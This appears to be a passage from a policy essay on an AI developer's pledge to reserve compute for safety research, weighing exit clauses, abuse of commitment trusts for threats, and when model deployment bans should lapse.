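Higher rents alone do not show that the reservation was a mistake. They make the promise more expensive for Alder, but without the reserve, researchers would have to pay those rents themselves. Alder would have a better case for changing the reservation if safety research turned out to need more people and fewer chips, or if the work on the reserved cluster mainly made AI systems more powerful. It might also have a case if it were in serious trouble. If its fleet fell to 250,000 chips, the minimum of 50,000 would take up a fifth of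 its compute when it could least spare it.

Alder's managers will be tempted to call an expensive promise a mistake. Exits should therefore allow changes to what the researchers receive without letting Alder profit from those changes.

### Exits and how Alder could abuse them

| Exit | How Alder could abuse it | How to limit the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset date after ten years | Neglect the cluster towards the end and refuse to renew | Keep the full deposit and the service tests until the last day |
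| Review every three years | Find a reason for a cut at every review | Limit each cut to one percentage point and require five trustees' consent |
| Substitution of equal value | Choose the measure that makes its offer look generous | Let the trust choose the measure |
| Emergency exit | Call a rival's new product an emergency | List the events that qualify and require Alder to repay the hours |

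A sunset date limits how long a mistake can last without anyone having to prove it was a mistake. But a promise that ends in 2036 gives no protection in 2037, which might be when safety researchers need chips most. The parties should decide on renewal two years before the end, so that researchers have time to look for compute elsewhere if Alder declines to renew.

Reviews can let Alder correct a mistake sooner, because its board would need only one vote instead of two a year apart. It would still need the trustees' consent. If Alder won the largest possible cut, one percentage point, at every review, the share would be 10% for three years, 9% for the next three, 8% for three more and 7% in the final year. The average would be 8.8%, which is an acceptable worst case. Without the one-point limit, a single lenient group of trustees could approve a cut to 1%.

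Substitution can replace chips that researchers no longer need with something more useful, such as newer chips or money for salaries, but equal value is hard to measure. Suppose Alder wants to take back 30,000 H200s and provide H100s instead. If value is measured in operations, it would owe 30,000 H100s. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives October list prices for Nebius, a cloud company. An H200 rented for 1.2 times as much as an H100, so Alder would owe 36,000. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who wanted 16 H100 servers but would have accepted 10 with H200s. At that ratio, Alder would owe 48,000. The deal prices of $6.53 for the H200 and $2.74 for the H100 would give more than 71,000, although they come from different months and may use different methods.

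If Alder could choose among these measures, it could halve what it owed without breaking its word. But a trust with an unlimited veto could refuse a sensible swap until Alder paid far more than the chips were worth. One compromise is to let the trust choose the measure and add 10%, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Alder would then gain little from a swap unless the new arrangement was better.

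An emergency exit should cover events such as a fire, a long power cut or a cyberattack that Alder can only contain by shutting chips down. It should not cover falling profits or a rival's new model, because the promise is meant to withstand those pressures. Alder could suspend the reserve for at most 30 days in any year without asking anyone. At $5 per chip-hour, 30 days of the reserve are worth $180 million, so Alder would have a strong reason to declare an emergency without a real one. To reduce that incentive, Alder should have to make up each lost chip-hour with 1.25 chip-hours within six months.

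Substitution is the most useful of these exits because it lets the research change without making it easy for Alder to abandon. A sunset date is still necessary in case the whole idea turns out to be wrong. If Alder had to drop one exit, it should probably drop the emergency exit, since the 90 days for making up missing hours already cover most accidents.

### The same tools can make threats

A trust with a large deposit can also make a harmful promise credible. Suppose Alder runs software for a country's hospitals and wants to stop its parliament from passing a new tax. Alder announces that it will cut the hospitals off if the tax passes, and deposits $3 billion that it will lose if it doesn't follow through. The parliament might otherwise have expected Alder to back down and keep its customers, but backing down would now cost Alder $3 billion.

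Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" for this reason. In one of their examples, a criminal who locks a victim's files can extort money more easily by proving that payment will unlock them. They also warn of a race to commit first. If the parliament had already bound itself to pass the tax, neither side could back down, and the hospitals would lose their software.

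Better locks and larger deposits can't remove this danger, because they strengthen threats as well. The trust's founding document should let it accept deposits only for the supply of research computing. Courts could also refuse to enforce a forfeit that rewards a company for harming other people, and probably would in a case as clear as the hospital one. A company might get around both safeguards by using a foreign trustee or an automatic system that no court controls.

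Automatic systems can also act by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built one, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear response if an attack disabled its leaders. Hammond and colleagues also describe an American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it. Alder's contract can safely make the forfeits automatic, since the trust can return money it took by mistake, but it should not automatically destroy chips, because that can't be undone.

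Rivals can also exploit a promise to help. If they know that Alder must keep funding shared research, they may cut their own safety teams and use the published results. Safety research might then grow by less than the 50,000 chips would otherwise allow, though the public would still benefit from the results.

### Why a deployment ban is different

If Alder reserves too much compute, it loses the use of chips worth about $2.19 billion a year, but somebody else uses them for research. If it wrongly bans a model's deployment, people who needed the model bear much of the loss.

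Suppose Alder promises to withhold any model that is good at breaking into computers. The same ability can help a hospital find and fix weaknesses before criminals do. Tests will also make mistakes. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, Alder will withhold nine dangerous models and nine harmless ones. Large penalties for breaking the promise would keep all 18 off the market, including the harmless ones.

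*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a related problem as a race between two developers. A developer that skips precautions moves s times as fast but may lose all its winnings in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s (33% when s is 1.5), the two developers are better off overall when they skip precautions, so penalising everyone who skips them makes the developers worse off. The paper proposes letting developers choose whether to promise safe conduct and penalising only those who break a promise. It finds that this works better across the short races it models.

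The 33% figure would be a poor guide for real models because, in the paper's payoffs, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, whereas a real one could harm millions of other people. But the result supports penalties that depend on what a company agreed to do, and it shows why a fixed trigger can cause harm when the risk is lower than expected.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends making commitments conditional on warning signs. For measures that would hurt a company and be ineffective if it acted alone, the site suggests promising to act once all the other leading developers give assurances that they will too. Alder's research reserve does not need that condition, because its researchers can do useful work whatever rivals do. A ban may need it if another company is about to release a similar model. Alder would then have to specify in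 advance what assurances it would accept, because otherwise it could always claim that its rivals' assurances were inadequate.

When a ban ends should depend on how Alder wants to release the model. A ban on offering a hosted service to a few hospitals and security companies could lapse after 90 days unless an independent tester confirms the danger, because Alder can switch the service off if something goes wrong. The 90 days should start only when the tester has full access, since Alder could otherwise delay the test until the ban expired. A ban on publishing the weights should stay in force until the tester clears the model, because Alder could never retrieve the copies.
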